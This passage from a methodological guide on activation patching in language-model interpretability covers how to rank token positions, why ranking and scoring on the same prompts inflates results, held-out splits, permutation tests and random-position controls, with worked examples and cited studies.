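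Joint patching can also reveal effects that look negligible when positions are patched one at a time. In a second experiment, *Temporal Preference Concepts* asks the model whether a goal is short-term or long-term, using prompts with 34 positions. Patching the attention output at the final position picked out layers 21, 24, 26 and 30. Patching all 34 positions at once instead put layers 18, 24, 26 and 30 at the top, excluding layer 0, where the patch mostly swaps the input text. The paper suggests that layer 18 makes small contributions at several positions that are noticeable only when combined. That is plausible, but the paper gives detailed single-position results only for the final position, so a stronger effect at another position is hard to rule out.

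*Logical Judgments Under Pressure* (2026) reports an even larger contrast. It studies learned prefixes, trained vectors placed before a prompt, that change a model's verdict on a syllogism. In 36 cases with Qwen3.6, restoring the original states at all prompt tokens removed 80% of the change. Restoring them at the answer token alone removed 5%, and restoring them at the syllogism's tokens removed none. Either the other prompt tokens carried most of the effect or the groups of tokens mattered only in combination. In Qwen3-8B, restoring all prompt tokens removed 82% of the change, but restoring the answer token alone removed 43%.

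Patching more positions can reverse the effect. *Represented but Ignored* (2026), a study of how audio-language models use intonation, found that patching every position could shift the output in the opposite direction from patching the answer position alone. The paper presents this as further evidence that the answer position is the important one. It also means a full patch isn't always an upper limit on the effect of patching fewer positions.

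### How reliable a ranking is

So far we have treated the single-position effects as known exactly, but each patch gives an exact result only for one pair of prompts. Another corruption of the same prompt may give a different result. In *RIFT*, Jin, Dong and Li (2026) measured the effect of replacing each of 12 tokens in a prompt with a random token of the same kind, then repeated the measurements with different random replacements. They did this for nine sets of 64 prompts, using four models. The average rank correlation between the two sets of effects was only 0.59 to 0.71.

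Much of that agreement came from the obviously relevant tokens. On the synthetic tasks, where the model had to look up an answer in a list of records, agreement among tokens outside the relevant records was only 0.29 to 0.43. If an effect has one or two strong positions, a top-five ranking may be reliable for those and almost random for the rest. Jin and colleagues replaced input tokens rather than internal states, and deliberately included many relevant tokens among the 12. A ranking of all 100 positions, most of them irrelevant, could well be less stable.

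Averaging over several corruptions makes the ranking more reliable. The Spearman–Brown formula predicts that the average of n measurements has a reliability of nr / (1 + (n − 1)r), where r is the agreement between two single measurements. Reaching a reliability of 0.9 takes six corruptions if r is 0.6 and 21 if r is 0.3. Jin and colleagues note that the formula is only a rough guide here, because it assumes the measurements are interchangeable and because their correlations are based on ranks.

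They also propose a ranking that needs much less computation. It scores each token by the strongest single route through the attention weights from that token to the answer. Its rank correlation with the measured effects was 0.52 to 0.68, and computing it took at most 3.4 milliseconds per prompt. A gradient-based score had a correlation of only 0.18 to 0.33 on the synthetic tasks. Attention flow, an older method that adds up many routes, did even worse. In the Qwen3 models, it ranked the tokens from earliest to latest in 383 of 384 prompts, regardless of their content. A fast ranking is therefore best used to choose candidate tokens, whose effects can then be measured by patching.

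Effects also vary between prompts. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) computed exact causal scores for the connections between components in GPT-2 small. The standard deviation of a connection's score across inputs was often about half its mean. When the scores were estimated from gradients instead, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

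They then tested how this affects which circuit is selected, where a circuit is a small set of connections meant to account for a behaviour. They resampled the data 100 times and selected a circuit each time, using gradient estimates and three models. The average overlap between two circuits, measured as shared connections divided by connections that appear in either, was 0.561. By the same measure, two sets of five positions score 0.67 if they share four and 0.43 if they share three.

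Circuits can differ greatly and still perform equally well. In one comparison on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, Méloux and colleagues changed both how they combined scores across prompts and the type of patch. One version selected 28 connections and the other 10, and the reported overlap of 0.086 implies that they shared only three. Yet the two circuits disagreed with the full model on almost the same share of inputs, 0.19 and 0.20. So even when a top-k set scores well, other sets of k positions might have worked too.

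The results concern connections, but the same check is easy to run on positions. A researcher can resample the 200 prompt pairs with replacement, rank the positions again, and record how often each one makes the top five. This requires no new model runs because the single-position effects are already available. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest an average overlap above 0.8 as a minimum for calling a circuit stable. For sets of five, that would require at least 40% of pairs of resamples to choose the same five positions.

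### Signed or absolute effects

Some positions push the answer the wrong way, so the researcher must choose between ranking by signed effect and ranking by absolute size. Suppose four positions have additive effects of +1.2, +0.9, −0.8 and +0.3. The top three by absolute size recover 1.3 points, while the top three by signed effect recover 2.4. Signed ranking is the natural choice because the test measures how much of the effect a few positions can restore. It also leaves out harmful positions that the full patch includes, so the top-k set can recover more than the full patch.

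Ranking by absolute score is useful for finding every component that influences the answer, including those that oppose it. In the gradient-based results of *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, attention at layers 20 to 24 peaked at scores of about 55 to 65, while layer 25 scored about −37. An absolute ranking would put layer 25 among the most important, whereas a signed ranking would put it near the bottom.

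The ranking also depends on whether the researcher takes absolute values before or after averaging over prompts. A position with an effect of +0.4 on half of the prompts and −0.4 on the other half has a signed average of 0. Taking absolute values first gives 0.4, which ranks it above a position with a steady effect of +0.3. Kramár and colleagues take absolute values first so that they don't miss an important component whose effects on different prompts cancel out. But for a top-k set meant to restore the answer on new prompts, the steady position is the better choice.

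### One ranking per prompt or one per template

Averaging the effects at each position over all prompts produces one ranking for the template and reduces noise. If a position's effect has a standard deviation of half its mean, the standard error after 200 independent prompts is about 3.5 percent of the mean. But averaging would hide an effect whose position changes from prompt to prompt, like that of the door code in the earlier example.

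Ranking positions separately for each prompt would find the door code. This uses the same patched runs but skips the averaging, so each position's score comes from a single comparison. The ranking also can't be tested on new prompts, because every prompt needs its own, and scoring the chosen positions on the same run used to choose them inflates the result. A partial solution is to rank positions with one corruption of the prompt and score them with another, for example changing "Colosseum" first to "Eiffel Tower" and then to "Louvre". The agreement of 0.59 to 0.71 in RIFT gives a rough idea of how well such a ranking might transfer.

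When the important positions vary between inputs but have recognisable roles, the researcher can average effects by role instead of by position, as Haklay and colleagues do. The researcher needs to define the roles before looking at the effects. Otherwise, they could choose roles that fit the positions that happened to score well.

### Fixing k before scoring

The researcher also needs to fix k before scoring the set on held-out prompts, to avoid trying several values and reporting only the most impressive result. A single value such as k = 5 works if there is a reason for it, such as a monitor that can read only five positions. Otherwise, it is better to fix a short grid, such as 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20, and report every result. With a single ranking, each larger set contains the smaller ones, so the grid takes only five patched runs per held-out prompt. If the prompts vary in length, the grid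 can use percentages of the eligible positions instead.

The ranking prompts can be used to choose k, for example by looking for a sharp drop in effect after the fourth position, as long as the held-out prompts play no part in the choice. The same applies to the ranking procedure, the treatment of signs and the rule for breaking ties. When testing their own method, Jin and colleagues explored several scores on 192 prompts for each of two models, then fixed the code, sample sizes and decision rule before measuring any effects on new prompts. They also stored a cryptographic hash of the files, a short fingerprint that would reveal any later change.

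## Why ranking and scoring on the same prompts inflates the result

A position can rank in the top five because it matters in general, or because it happened to matter more than usual on the prompts the researcher used. Only the general effect carries over to new prompts, so if the researcher scores the top five on the same prompts that ranked them, chance inflates the score. This is called selection bias, and it can make an effect that is spread evenly over 100 positions look concentrated in five.

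### The size of the bias when all positions matter equally

Suppose each of 100 positions has a true effect of 0.009, measured as a recovery fraction, and the effects add up. Patching all 100 positions then recovers 0.90, as in the invented example, and patching any five recovers 5 × 0.009 = 0.045. The researcher estimates each effect from 100 prompts, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.02. Because the true effects are identical, the ranking of the estimates depends only on these errors.

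On average, the five largest of 100 such errors lie 2.51, 2.15, 1.95, 1.80 and 1.69 standard deviations above zero, a mean of 2.02. The expected score of the top five is therefore

5 × 0.009 + 5 × 0.02 × 2.02 = 0.045 + 0.202 ≈ 0.25

The top five positions seem to account for 27 percent of the full patch's effect but actually account for 5 percent. Patching them together on the same prompts doesn't remove the error. If the effects add up within each prompt, the joint patch also gives 0.25, because these are the prompts on which the five positions had unusually large effects.

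In general, the bias is k × (s / √n) × c. Here s is the standard deviation of a position's effect from prompt to prompt (0.2 in this case), n is the number of prompts, and c is the average of the k largest values among as many standard normal draws as there are positions. Changing one quantity at a time gives these expected scores:

| Prompts | Positions | k | True effect of the top k | Apparent effect |
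|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 5 | 0.045 | 0.25 |
| 25 | 100 | 5 | 0.045 | 0.45 |
| 400 | 100 | 5 | 0.045 | 0.15 |
| 1,600 | 100 | 5 | 0.045 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 20 | 5 | 0.045 | 0.17 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 5 | 0.045 | 0.33 |
| 100 | 100 | 1 | 0.009 | 0.06 |
| 100 | 100 | 20 | 0.18 | 0.73 |
| 100 | 100 | 50 | 0.45 | 1.24 |

Quadrupling the number of prompts halves the bias. The number of positions matters less. Going from 100 to 1,000 positions raises the bias from 0.20 to 0.29. The total bias grows with k until the set includes half of the positions, then shrinks to zero at k = 100, where the set includes every position and there is nothing left to choose. At k = 50, the chosen half seems to recover 1.24, more than the full patch does, because the other half seems to have a negative effect. The five lowest-ranked positions in the first row also seem to contribute −0.16, so a researcher might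 wrongly conclude that they work against the answer.

The bias is smaller if the errors are correlated between positions. Some prompts may make every position matter more, and this shared variation doesn't affect the ranking. A correlation of 0.5 would reduce the bias from 0.20 to 0.14. The bias also depends on how much the effects vary between prompts. The standard deviation of 0.2 used here is deliberately high, at 22 times the mean effect. Méloux and colleagues often found a standard deviation of about half the mean for their exact scores, which would reduce the bias here to only 0.005.

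Real differences between positions also reduce the inflation, because the ranking then reflects more than noise. If the true effects varied around 0.009 with a standard deviation of 0.02, the same as that of the errors, the top five positions would appear to have a combined effect of 0.33, when their true combined effect would be 0.19.

### From 0.60 to 0.45 on new prompts

In the invented example, the recovery fraction of the top five positions falls from 0.60 on the prompts used to rank them to (1.25 + 1.0) / 5.0 = 0.45 on held-out prompts. Their share of the full patch falls from 67 to 50 percent. A quarter of the original score was therefore due to chance. If the effect were evenly spread, the score would have fallen to about 0.045, so most of the original 0.60 was real.

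The held-out score is a fair estimate for the five positions the researcher chose, but another five might do better, since noise in the ranking can push out a position that belongs there. Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026), in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, derive a condition under which a ranking finds the right set. They rank attention heads, but the mathematics applies equally to positions. With N candidates and n independent prompt pairs, the ranking is right with probability at least 1 − δ if the true scores just above and below the cut-off differ by more than

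2s × √(2 ln(2N/δ) / n)

For 100 positions, 100 prompts, s = 0.2 and δ = 0.05, the guarantee requires the fifth and sixth positions to differ by more than 0.16. If they differed by only 0.02, it would require about 6,600 prompts. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a ranking will often succeed with fewer prompts.

### Why exact measurements can still be biased

A forward pass involves no chance, so patching position 37 in a given pair of prompts gives the same logit difference every time, apart from tiny rounding differences. If the researcher claims only that the top five positions recover 0.60 on these particular prompts, that figure needs no correction.

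The error appears when the result is applied to other prompts. Suppose half of all prompts are type A and half are type B. Restoring position 12 recovers 0.3 on type A and 0.1 on type B, while restoring position 37 does the reverse. A researcher with a single prompt will rank position 12 first if it is type A and position 37 first if it is type B, and will report 0.3 in both cases. Even though every measurement is exact, either position recovers only 0.2 on average over new prompts.

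The same applies to anything else that the claim covers but the experiment holds fixed. The top five positions for Eiffel Tower donors may score lower with donors about the Louvre. If the researcher corrupts prompts with random noise, as Meng and colleagues did, different noise may put other positions at the top. If the outcome depends on text that the model generates by random sampling, a new sample may also change the ranking.

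Evaluating on a separate batch doesn't remove the inflation if the batch repeats the same prompts. Li and colleagues gave a model sequences of the symbols B and C and measured how changing their counts affected its preference between two answer words. In three of their four orderings, the counts determine the entire sequence, so the separate batches for selecting and evaluating heads, with 48 and 96 rows per count, repeated the same prompts. The search also chose the same heads in all five runs, but they point out that this doesn't show the choice would be stable on new prompts.

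### Double dipping in neuroscience

*Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* (Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues, 2009) warned neuroscientists against selecting data and then analysing the selection in a way that isn't independent of how they chose it. Statisticians already knew this problem well, but 57 of 134 brain-imaging papers published in five leading journals in 2008 had it, and another 20 gave too little information to tell. Kriegeskorte and colleagues did not conclude that the papers' main claims were wrong, since the distortion may often have been small or irrelevant to those claims.

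The inflation can be very large. In one demonstration, researchers used brain scans of people who looked at pictures while doing one of two tasks. They selected the voxels, small volumes of brain tissue, that differed between any two conditions. They then trained a classifier on the odd-numbered scanning runs and tested it on the even-numbered ones. It identified both the task and the type of picture with over 90 percent accuracy, but it did equally well on random numbers. Although the training and test runs were separate, the researchers had used both to select the voxels. When they selected voxels without the test runs, accuracy on random numbers fell to chance. On the real scans, it fell to chance for the task and to about 75 percent for the type of picture.

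A patching experiment can go wrong in the same way if a researcher ranks positions on all 200 pairs and only then sets 100 aside for scoring, because those 100 pairs have already been used to choose the ranking.

Strict significance tests don't solve the problem either. In a simulation, Kriegeskorte and colleagues made a region respond equally to conditions A and B but not to D. They located the region by comparing A with D, properly correcting for the number of voxels tested, and then compared A with B in the voxels they had found. The test reported a false difference at the 5 percent level in 20 of 100 simulations, because voxels whose noise raised their response to A were more likely to be selected. Likewise, if a researcher ranks positions with Eiffel Tower donors and finds, on the same prompts, that the top five respond more to those donors than to Louvre donors, the ranking alone could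 have produced the difference.

They advised first analysing every location without selecting any. If selection is necessary, the researcher should either show that it can't bias the result or score the selection on independent data. For cross-validation, which rotates the held-out data, they recommended repeating the selection in every rotation. A decade later, *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* still warned authors and reviewers about selecting and scoring on the same data.

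### Splitting the prompts

The simplest remedy is a single split:

1. Divide the 200 prompt pairs at random into two sets of 100 before measuring any effects.
2. Use the first set to choose the layer, the outcome, the ranking method and k, and then to choose the top k positions.
3. Patch those positions together on the second set and report the recovery fraction.

Ranking positions on half of the prompts and scoring the chosen set on the other half tests that particular set on new prompts of the same kind. The ranking and the score are both noisier because each uses only half of the prompts. With the errors assumed earlier, the standard error of the held-out score would be 0.02 × √5 = 0.045. An effect of 0.45 would be clear, but one of 0.045 would be hard to distinguish from zero.

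The researcher has to make every choice using the first set of prompts, before scoring the held-out set. Suppose the researcher instead scores the top five positions at 20 layers on the held-out prompts and reports the best layer. If the errors are independent, this adds about 1.87 × 0.045 = 0.08 to the score, so an evenly spread effect of 0.045 looks like 0.13. Trying several values of k or several outcomes on the held-out prompts causes the same problem, as does returning to the first set to revise the choices after a disappointing held-out result.

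Cross-fitting uses every prompt for both ranking and scoring, but never in the same round. The researcher divides the pairs into five groups of 40, ranks positions on four groups, scores the top five positions on the remaining group, and repeats this until each group has been used once for scoring. Each round may select a different set of positions, so the average of the five scores estimates how well the whole procedure works, including the ranking, rather than how well any one set works.

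*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction for benchmark scores, which developers can inflate by trying many prompts on the test questions and reporting the best score. It distinguishes which prompt did best on those questions from how well a prompt chosen this way will do on new ones. A researcher building a monitor that will always read the same five positions needs the score of that fixed set, but to claim that ranking can find positions that carry an effect, they need the score of the ranking procedure.

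Repeating the split shows how much the result depends on one random division. The researcher splits the prompts in half 200 times, ranks the positions on one half and scores on the other, and reports the median score, the spread, and how often each position makes the top five. The 200 scores all come from the same prompts, so more splits make the average steadier but don't add data, and the spread isn't a confidence interval for new prompts. Zhang and colleagues derive such intervals by reweighting the individual test items, since each item affects both the selection and the score. Their theory requires selection weights that change smoothly with the scores, so a strict top-five cut-off would need a clear gap between the fifth- and sixth-ranked positions.

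Holding out whole templates is a harder test because it checks whether the effect holds when the wording changes. With four templates of 50 pairs each, the researcher ranks positions on three templates, scores them on the fourth, and repeats until each template has been held out once. To do this, the researcher needs to match positions across templates by role.

The costs below are for the invented example, restoring one position at a time and reusing the stored single-position effects wherever possible:

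| Procedure | Forward passes | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| One split, 100 and 100 | 10,500 | One chosen set on new prompts |
| Cross-fitting, 5 groups | 20,600 | The whole procedure on new prompts |
| Repeated split halves, 200 splits | Up to 40,400 | Dependence on the split, and stability of the ranking |
| Holding out each of 4 templates | 20,600 | The whole procedure on new wording |

Robbani (2026), in *Readable, Faithful, Used*, combines two of these methods. The study asks whether Mistral-7B represents demographic groups as similar when those groups give similar answers in surveys. It compares 1,089 locations in the model: 1,024 attention heads, 33 readings of the residual stream and 32 MLP outputs. Each location's score is the rank correlation between the distances separating the groups inside the model and the distances between their real survey answers. Robbani chose the best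 location on three prompt templates and scored it on a fourth, and separately chose it on half of the groups and scored it on the other half, 200 times. For attention heads, the results were as follows:

| Groups defined by | Best head, scored on the same data | Held-out range from the two methods |
|---|---|---|
| Age and party | 0.74 | 0.59–0.63 |
| Education and income | 0.68 | 0.58–0.63 |
| Religion and party | 0.60 | 0.50–0.52 |
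| Race and party | 0.61 | 0.41–0.52 |
| Race and ideology | 0.50 | 0.30–0.41 |
| Race and religion | 0.45 | 0.21–0.32 |

The weakest correlation lost the largest share of its value, as we would expect if noise played a larger part in choosing the top head. The choice of head was also least stable for that correlation. For race and religion, no head ranked first in more than 22 of the 200 splits, while for religion and party, one head ranked first in 87.

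Selection can also happen informally. Robbani tested one head on all six types of group without reselecting it for each, but had first noticed it because it kept appearing in the top-ten lists for those same types. Robbani acknowledges this and looks for the same pattern in a second model family, where a different head scored between 0.35 and 0.58 on five of the six types.

*Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets* (Wang, 2026) applies repeated splits to patched positions. The prompts give a familiar word a new meaning, such as "small means big", and then ask for a synonym of "small". Wang took states from matching prompts that define a vague word instead and patched them in at three positions: the word being defined, its new meaning, and the later mention of the word. On all items, patching all three positions recovered between 0.11 and 0.36 more than patching the best pair, depending on the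 model.

Wang then split the items 200 times for each of five models, using one part to choose the layer, the point within the layer and the combination of positions, and the other part to score them. Three positions beat two on the held-out items by an average of 0.11 to 0.39, depending on the model, and did so in 83 to 100 percent of splits. In one model, which had only 14 items where the others had 32, the advantage fell from 0.36 without splitting to 0.19 with it, and ranged from −0.11 to 0.58 across splits. The advantage of the third position is therefore fairly convincing in three models and less certain in the two instruction-tuned ones, where the range across splits includes zero.

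### Near-duplicates and families of prompts

Splitting the prompts protects against selection bias only if the held-out prompts aren't near-copies of the ranking prompts. If one set contains "The Eiffel Tower is in" and the other "The Eiffel Tower is located in", the two will probably share whatever made certain positions look important. Suppose half of the held-out prompts have a counterpart in the ranking set that behaves identically. In the evenly spread example, the held-out score would keep half of the bias, giving 0.045 + 0.101 ≈ 0.15, more than three times the true value of 0.045.

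Wang's list of antonyms includes both "hot means cold" and "cold means hot". If both were among the patched items, a random split could easily have put them on opposite sides. It is safer to group prompts into families that share a template, a subject or a source sentence, and assign each whole family to one side.

Families also increase the standard error if their prompts tend to give similar results, because 20 similar prompts contain less information than 20 unrelated ones. The usual formula for the effective number of prompts is n / (1 + (m − 1)r), where n is the total number of prompts, m is the size of each family and r is the correlation within it. For 100 prompts in five families of 20, with r = 0.3, the effective number is about 15. The standard error of each estimated effect rises from 0.02 to 0.052, and the selection bias for the top five rises from 0.20 to 0.52.

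Treating related observations as independent is called pseudoreplication. Lazic (2010), in *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies*, found it in 12 percent of the papers in one issue of *Nature Neuroscience* and suspected it in another 36 percent. The remedy is to average within each family, then calculate the uncertainty from the differences between families.

Treating related items as independent made a large difference in Robbani's patching experiments. Each type of group had 240 items, with 20 questions for each of 12 pairs of groups. Robbani patched all the heads in one layer at a time, then tested the best of the 32 layers and corrected for having chosen it. When the test treated the 240 items as independent, four of the six types had a significant effect at the 5 percent level. When it used the 12 pairs, none did, and the smallest p-value rose from 0.0005 to 0.066.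 One effect remained convincing, with a p-value of 0.002, at a layer Robbani had chosen before the sweep. More questions per pair would have helped little, and Robbani identifies the number of pairs as the main limit on follow-up work.

### Testing against shuffled data

Scoring the chosen set of positions on held-out prompts shows how large its effect is. A permutation test checks whether the search would have found an equally large effect in data with no real pattern.

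To test the maximum, the researcher flips a coin for each prompt and, on heads, reverses the signs of all 100 single-position effects together, which preserves the correlations between positions. The researcher then averages each position's effects over prompts, records the largest average, and repeats the process with new coin flips several thousand times. The p-value is the share of these maxima that are at least as large as the observed maximum. This test needs no new model runs. If the prompts come in families, one coin flip should apply to the whole family.

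Robbani instead shuffled the demographic group labels, recalculated the correlations for all 1,024 heads, and kept the highest, repeating this 2,000 times. With shuffled labels, the best head still averaged a correlation of 0.21 to 0.32, depending on the type of group. A correlation of 0.45 for race and religion is therefore less impressive than it looks, though it still passed the test (p = 0.0155).

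The null hypothesis of the sign-flipping test is that no position has any effect, so a significant maximum is evidence of some effect but does not show that the effect is concentrated. In the evenly spread example with 100 prompts, the largest average would have to exceed about 0.066 to be significant, and its expected value is 0.059. With 1,600 prompts, the threshold falls to 0.016 and the expected maximum to 0.022, so the test would usually give a significant result even though every position matters equally.

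To test for differences between positions, the researcher can shuffle the 100 effects among the positions separately within each prompt, then rank the positions and add up the top five again. In the evenly spread example, the shuffled scores average about 0.25, so a real score of 0.25 would not be evidence that the positions differ. But with enough prompts, even slight differences between positions become statistically significant, and the test would miss the door code because its position changes in every prompt.

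When the selection has several stages, the researcher has to repeat all of them on the shuffled data. Li and colleagues did this in their search for attention heads. The search ranked all 384 heads in Pythia-410M and kept 192, tested those one by one and kept 48, then greedily selected up to 12. For each trial, they randomly swapped the labels "high count" and "low count" within each matched pair of prompts and reran the whole search, including the choice of when to stop. They used separate prompts for selection and evaluation.

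None of the 99 trials matched the real score of 2.69. The p-value is (0 + 1) / (99 + 1) = 0.01, the smallest that 99 trials can give, and the 95 percent interval for the true chance of matching the score runs from 0 to 0.037. Only one of the four orderings had enough distinct prompts for this test. The score in this test was not expressed as a fraction of the original effect, because random swapping leaves the average difference between the two conditions too close to zero to divide by.

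To test positions, the researcher would swap the clean and corrupted labels in about half of the pairs in each trial and, for the same reason, score the results in logits. With one split of the 200 pairs, 99 trials would take about 30,400 forward passes, including those for the single-position effects in both directions. With greedy search, they would take nearly five million, because the researcher would have to repeat every step of the search in each trial. A significant result would show that the chosen positions have more influence than the search would find if the clean and corrupted prompts were interchangeable. Given enough prompts, five positions would also pass this test if the effect were spread evenly across all positions.

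## Building the random-position control

In the invented example, patching the top five positions recovers 0.45 on held-out prompts. This figure is hard to interpret without a baseline, so the researcher applies the same patch to random sets of five positions.

### Drawing the sets

The procedure has five steps:

1. List the eligible positions before measuring any effects.
2. Draw B random sets of k positions from the list.
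3. Patch each set on the held-out prompts, using the same layer, donors, direction and outcome as for the top k.
4. Average each set's logit differences over the prompts and convert the average to a recovery fraction.
5. Report all B fractions, for example as a histogram, with the top k and the full patch marked on it.

The random sets need exactly the same treatment as the top k, as *Demystifying Entropy-based Selection for Chain-of-Thought Compression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) illustrates. The study tests how much of its written reasoning a model needs to answer competition maths problems. It keeps only some of the tokens, then either has the model process the shortened text afresh or patches in the states that those tokens had in the full text. Averaged over six models, reaching 90 percent of the original performance took 73 percent of the reasoning when the tokens were chosen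 at random and not patched, but only 32 percent when they were patched. The patched states help because the model computed them while the missing tokens were still in its context. When the kept tokens were those containing digits, also patched, 9 percent was enough. That result should be compared with the 32 percent for patched random tokens, because comparing it with the unpatched 73 percent would make the digits look more than twice as efficient as they are.

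If the effects of the positions add up, we can predict the average of the random sets. Each position has a k/n chance of being in a given set, where n is the number of eligible positions, so on average it contributes k/n of its effect:

expected R = (k / n) × R of the full patch = (5 / 100) × 0.90 = 0.045

This corresponds to a logit difference of −0.775. The invented table gives −0.8, or an R of 0.04, so the two agree to within rounding.

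An average far from k/n of the full patch's effect suggests that the positions' effects aren't additive. Suppose ten positions hold copies of the same fact, and restoring any one of them recovers 0.90. A random set of five includes at least one copy 42 percent of the time, so the average is 0.37, eight times the additive prediction. If recovery instead requires both positions 12 and 37, a random set includes the pair only once in 495 draws, and the average falls to 0.002.

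When the effects add up, the average recovery is 0.045 however they are distributed across positions. If one position carries the whole effect, 95 percent of random sets recover nothing and 5 percent recover 0.90. If all 100 positions contribute equally, every set recovers 0.045. If five positions carry 0.09 each and the other 95 share the remaining 0.45 equally, 77 percent of the sets recover 0.02, 21 percent recover 0.11, and the rest recover more. Because the mean is the same in all three cases, the researcher should report the whole distribution.

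### The p-value and two kinds of variation

Let b be the number of random sets that recover at least as much as the top k. The p-value is

p = (b + 1) / (B + 1)

The null hypothesis is that the top-k set is no better than another random draw, so it is equally likely to take any rank among the B + 1 sets. Adding 1 to b counts the top-k set itself and prevents a p-value of zero, which no finite number of draws could justify.

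With B random draws, the smallest possible p-value is 1 / (B + 1), so 10 draws can't give a p-value below 0.09, while 99 can reach 0.01 and 999 can reach 0.001. On the 100 held-out prompts of the invented example, 999 sets take 99,900 forward passes. More draws don't always help. With k = 1 and 100 eligible positions, only 100 sets are possible, so the exact p-value can't fall below 0.01.

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, test circuits against a stricter null hypothesis, that the circuit beats at most a share q of random circuits. They test this by counting how many random circuits the circuit beats. When this test is applied to token positions, a top-k set that beats all B random sets has a p-value of q^B. At the 5 percent level, it takes 29 draws to show that the top k beats more than 90 percent of random sets, and 299 to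 show that it beats more than 99 percent.

The p-value describes variation between random sets on one collection of prompts. To test whether the advantage holds on new prompts, the researcher resamples the prompts, or whole families of related prompts, and recalculates the top-k recovery minus the random average each time. With the errors assumed in the earlier example of an evenly spread effect, the standard error of this difference is about 0.044 for 100 prompts. Nearly all of that error comes from the top-five recovery, so drawing more random sets would barely reduce it.

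Drawing a new random set for every prompt mixes variation between sets with variation between prompts. Suppose one position carries the whole effect of 0.90. If the researcher patches each random set on all 100 prompts, about one set in twenty recovers the full effect. If each prompt gets its own random set, the researcher has only one average, about 0.045 with a standard error of 0.02, and can't see from it that some fixed sets do as well as the full patch. A fixed top-k set therefore needs fixed random sets for comparison. New sets for every prompt are appropriate only if the researcher also ranks the positions separately for each prompt.

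The scores of random sets also vary by chance. Even if all positions had the same true effect, scores on 100 prompts would have a standard deviation of about 0.044 under the same assumptions. Spread in the histogram is therefore not enough to show that the positions differ in their true effect.

### Which positions belong in the pool

A random control is easy to beat if most of the eligible positions can't affect the answer. Suppose 20 of 100 positions have an effect of 0.045 each, and the other 80 are padding or come before the first token that differs between the prompts. Any five of the 20 recover 0.225. Five drawn from all 100 recover 0.045 on average, and only about one set in 4,900 matches the top five. The researcher would report a fivefold advantage and a very small p-value, even though the 20 positions that affect the answer all do so equally. Drawing the random positions from only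 those 20 would remove the advantage.

The researcher can remove padding and the positions before the first difference without measuring any effects. Later positions are harder to classify because an unchanged token, such as a full stop, may carry information by a middle layer but not at the input layer. The researcher should therefore exclude positions whose states are identical at the patched layer, not every position whose token is unchanged. Removing positions because their measured effects were small would bias the control in the other direction.

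*Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* (Lu, Modarressi and colleagues, 2026) shows how the pool changes a result. In the models it studies, each layer has several small networks, called experts. A router sends each token to only a few of them, and the rest contribute nothing. In Mixtral-8x7B, the pair of experts chosen in the clean run restored 0.303 more logits than random pairs drawn from all eight. The advantage was only 0.176 over other pairs drawn from the experts that the router used in either the clean or the corrupted run. The two figures come from 128 and 70 prompts respectively, so the pool may not explain the whole drop.

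The control also reversed one of their results. A single Mixtral expert, chosen using other prompts, restored 0.099 logits by itself, with a confidence interval above zero. But the other active experts restored 0.175 more on average, so the chosen expert was a poor candidate for where the model stores the fact.

If the top k are left out of the pool, the p-value formula no longer applies, because the top-k set couldn't have been one of the draws. In the invented example, leaving them out would also lower the expected recovery of a random set from 0.045 to 0.024, because the remaining 95 positions share only 0.45. The comparison is still useful for describing how the top five differ from the rest. Shi and colleagues similarly describe comparison with random circuits from outside the candidate circuit as an easier version of their test for whether a circuit is necessary.

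### Matching the random sets to the top k

The top five positions may have something in common that explains their effect. For example, they might all be in the question, or all be names. The researcher can test such explanations by drawing random sets that share the property:

| Property matched | What it rules out | When it hides the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Region of the prompt | Any five tokens in the question would do | The claim is that the question carries the effect |
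| Type of token | Any five names or numbers would do | The claim is about names or numbers |
| Distance from the last position | Any five tokens near the end would do | The model collects the information near the end |
| Contiguity | Any run of five tokens would do | The random runs overlap the phrase that carries the effect |
| Attention received | Any five heavily attended tokens would do | Later positions get the information by attending to these tokens |

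Token type explains a misleading result in *Demystifying Entropy-based Selection*. Earlier research had suggested shortening a model's reasoning by keeping its low-entropy tokens, the ones the model was most certain about when it wrote them. On maths problems, these tokens beat random ones for most amounts of text kept, but many of them were digits. After tokens with digits were excluded, the remaining low-entropy tokens did worse than random ones. With patching, reaching 90 percent of the original performance took 70 percent of the reasoning when keeping these tokens, compared with 32 percent when keeping random ones. A random control matched on the share of digits would have tested this explanation directly.

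A token's distance from the end matters because information takes several layers to travel. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) used pairs of words that split into the same number of tokens and differed in one of them. It patched the last token's state in Llama 2 7B to find the layer at which enough of the difference had arrived. This was layer 5 for three-token words that differed in the first token, and layer 2 for two-token words. When three-token words differed in the middle token, the information arrived about two layers earlier. At a given layer, nearby information may already have moved on while distant information is still at its source. Two equally important tokens can therefore have different effects because one is closer to the end.

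Researchers can also correct for position by weighting instead of drawing matched sets. *Target-Token Asymmetry Can Masquerade As Depth Specialization* (2026) compares how changes to early and late layers affect predictions in maths solutions and Wikipedia text. It weights the Wikipedia positions so that their distribution along the sequence matches that of the maths solutions. The difference between the two kinds of text persisted after this correction.

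Whether the control positions are adjacent can change the p-value by more than a factor of 50. Suppose an input has 100 positions, and the five tokens of one phrase contribute equally to the whole effect. Five positions drawn at random include at least three of those tokens only about once in 1,670 draws, but a random run of five adjacent positions does so about once in 19, because a run that overlaps the phrase often covers much of it. If the top five positions form a phrase, the researcher should compare them with other runs of five. There are only 96 such runs in 100 positions, so the p-value can't fall below about 0.01.

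Attention received is the riskiest property to match on. Some tokens, often including the first one in the prompt, attract a lot of attention regardless of content, and matching can show whether the top five are merely such tokens. But a position affects later ones only through attention. If a name matters because later positions attend to it, choosing control positions that receive as much attention removes part of the name's importance from the comparison.

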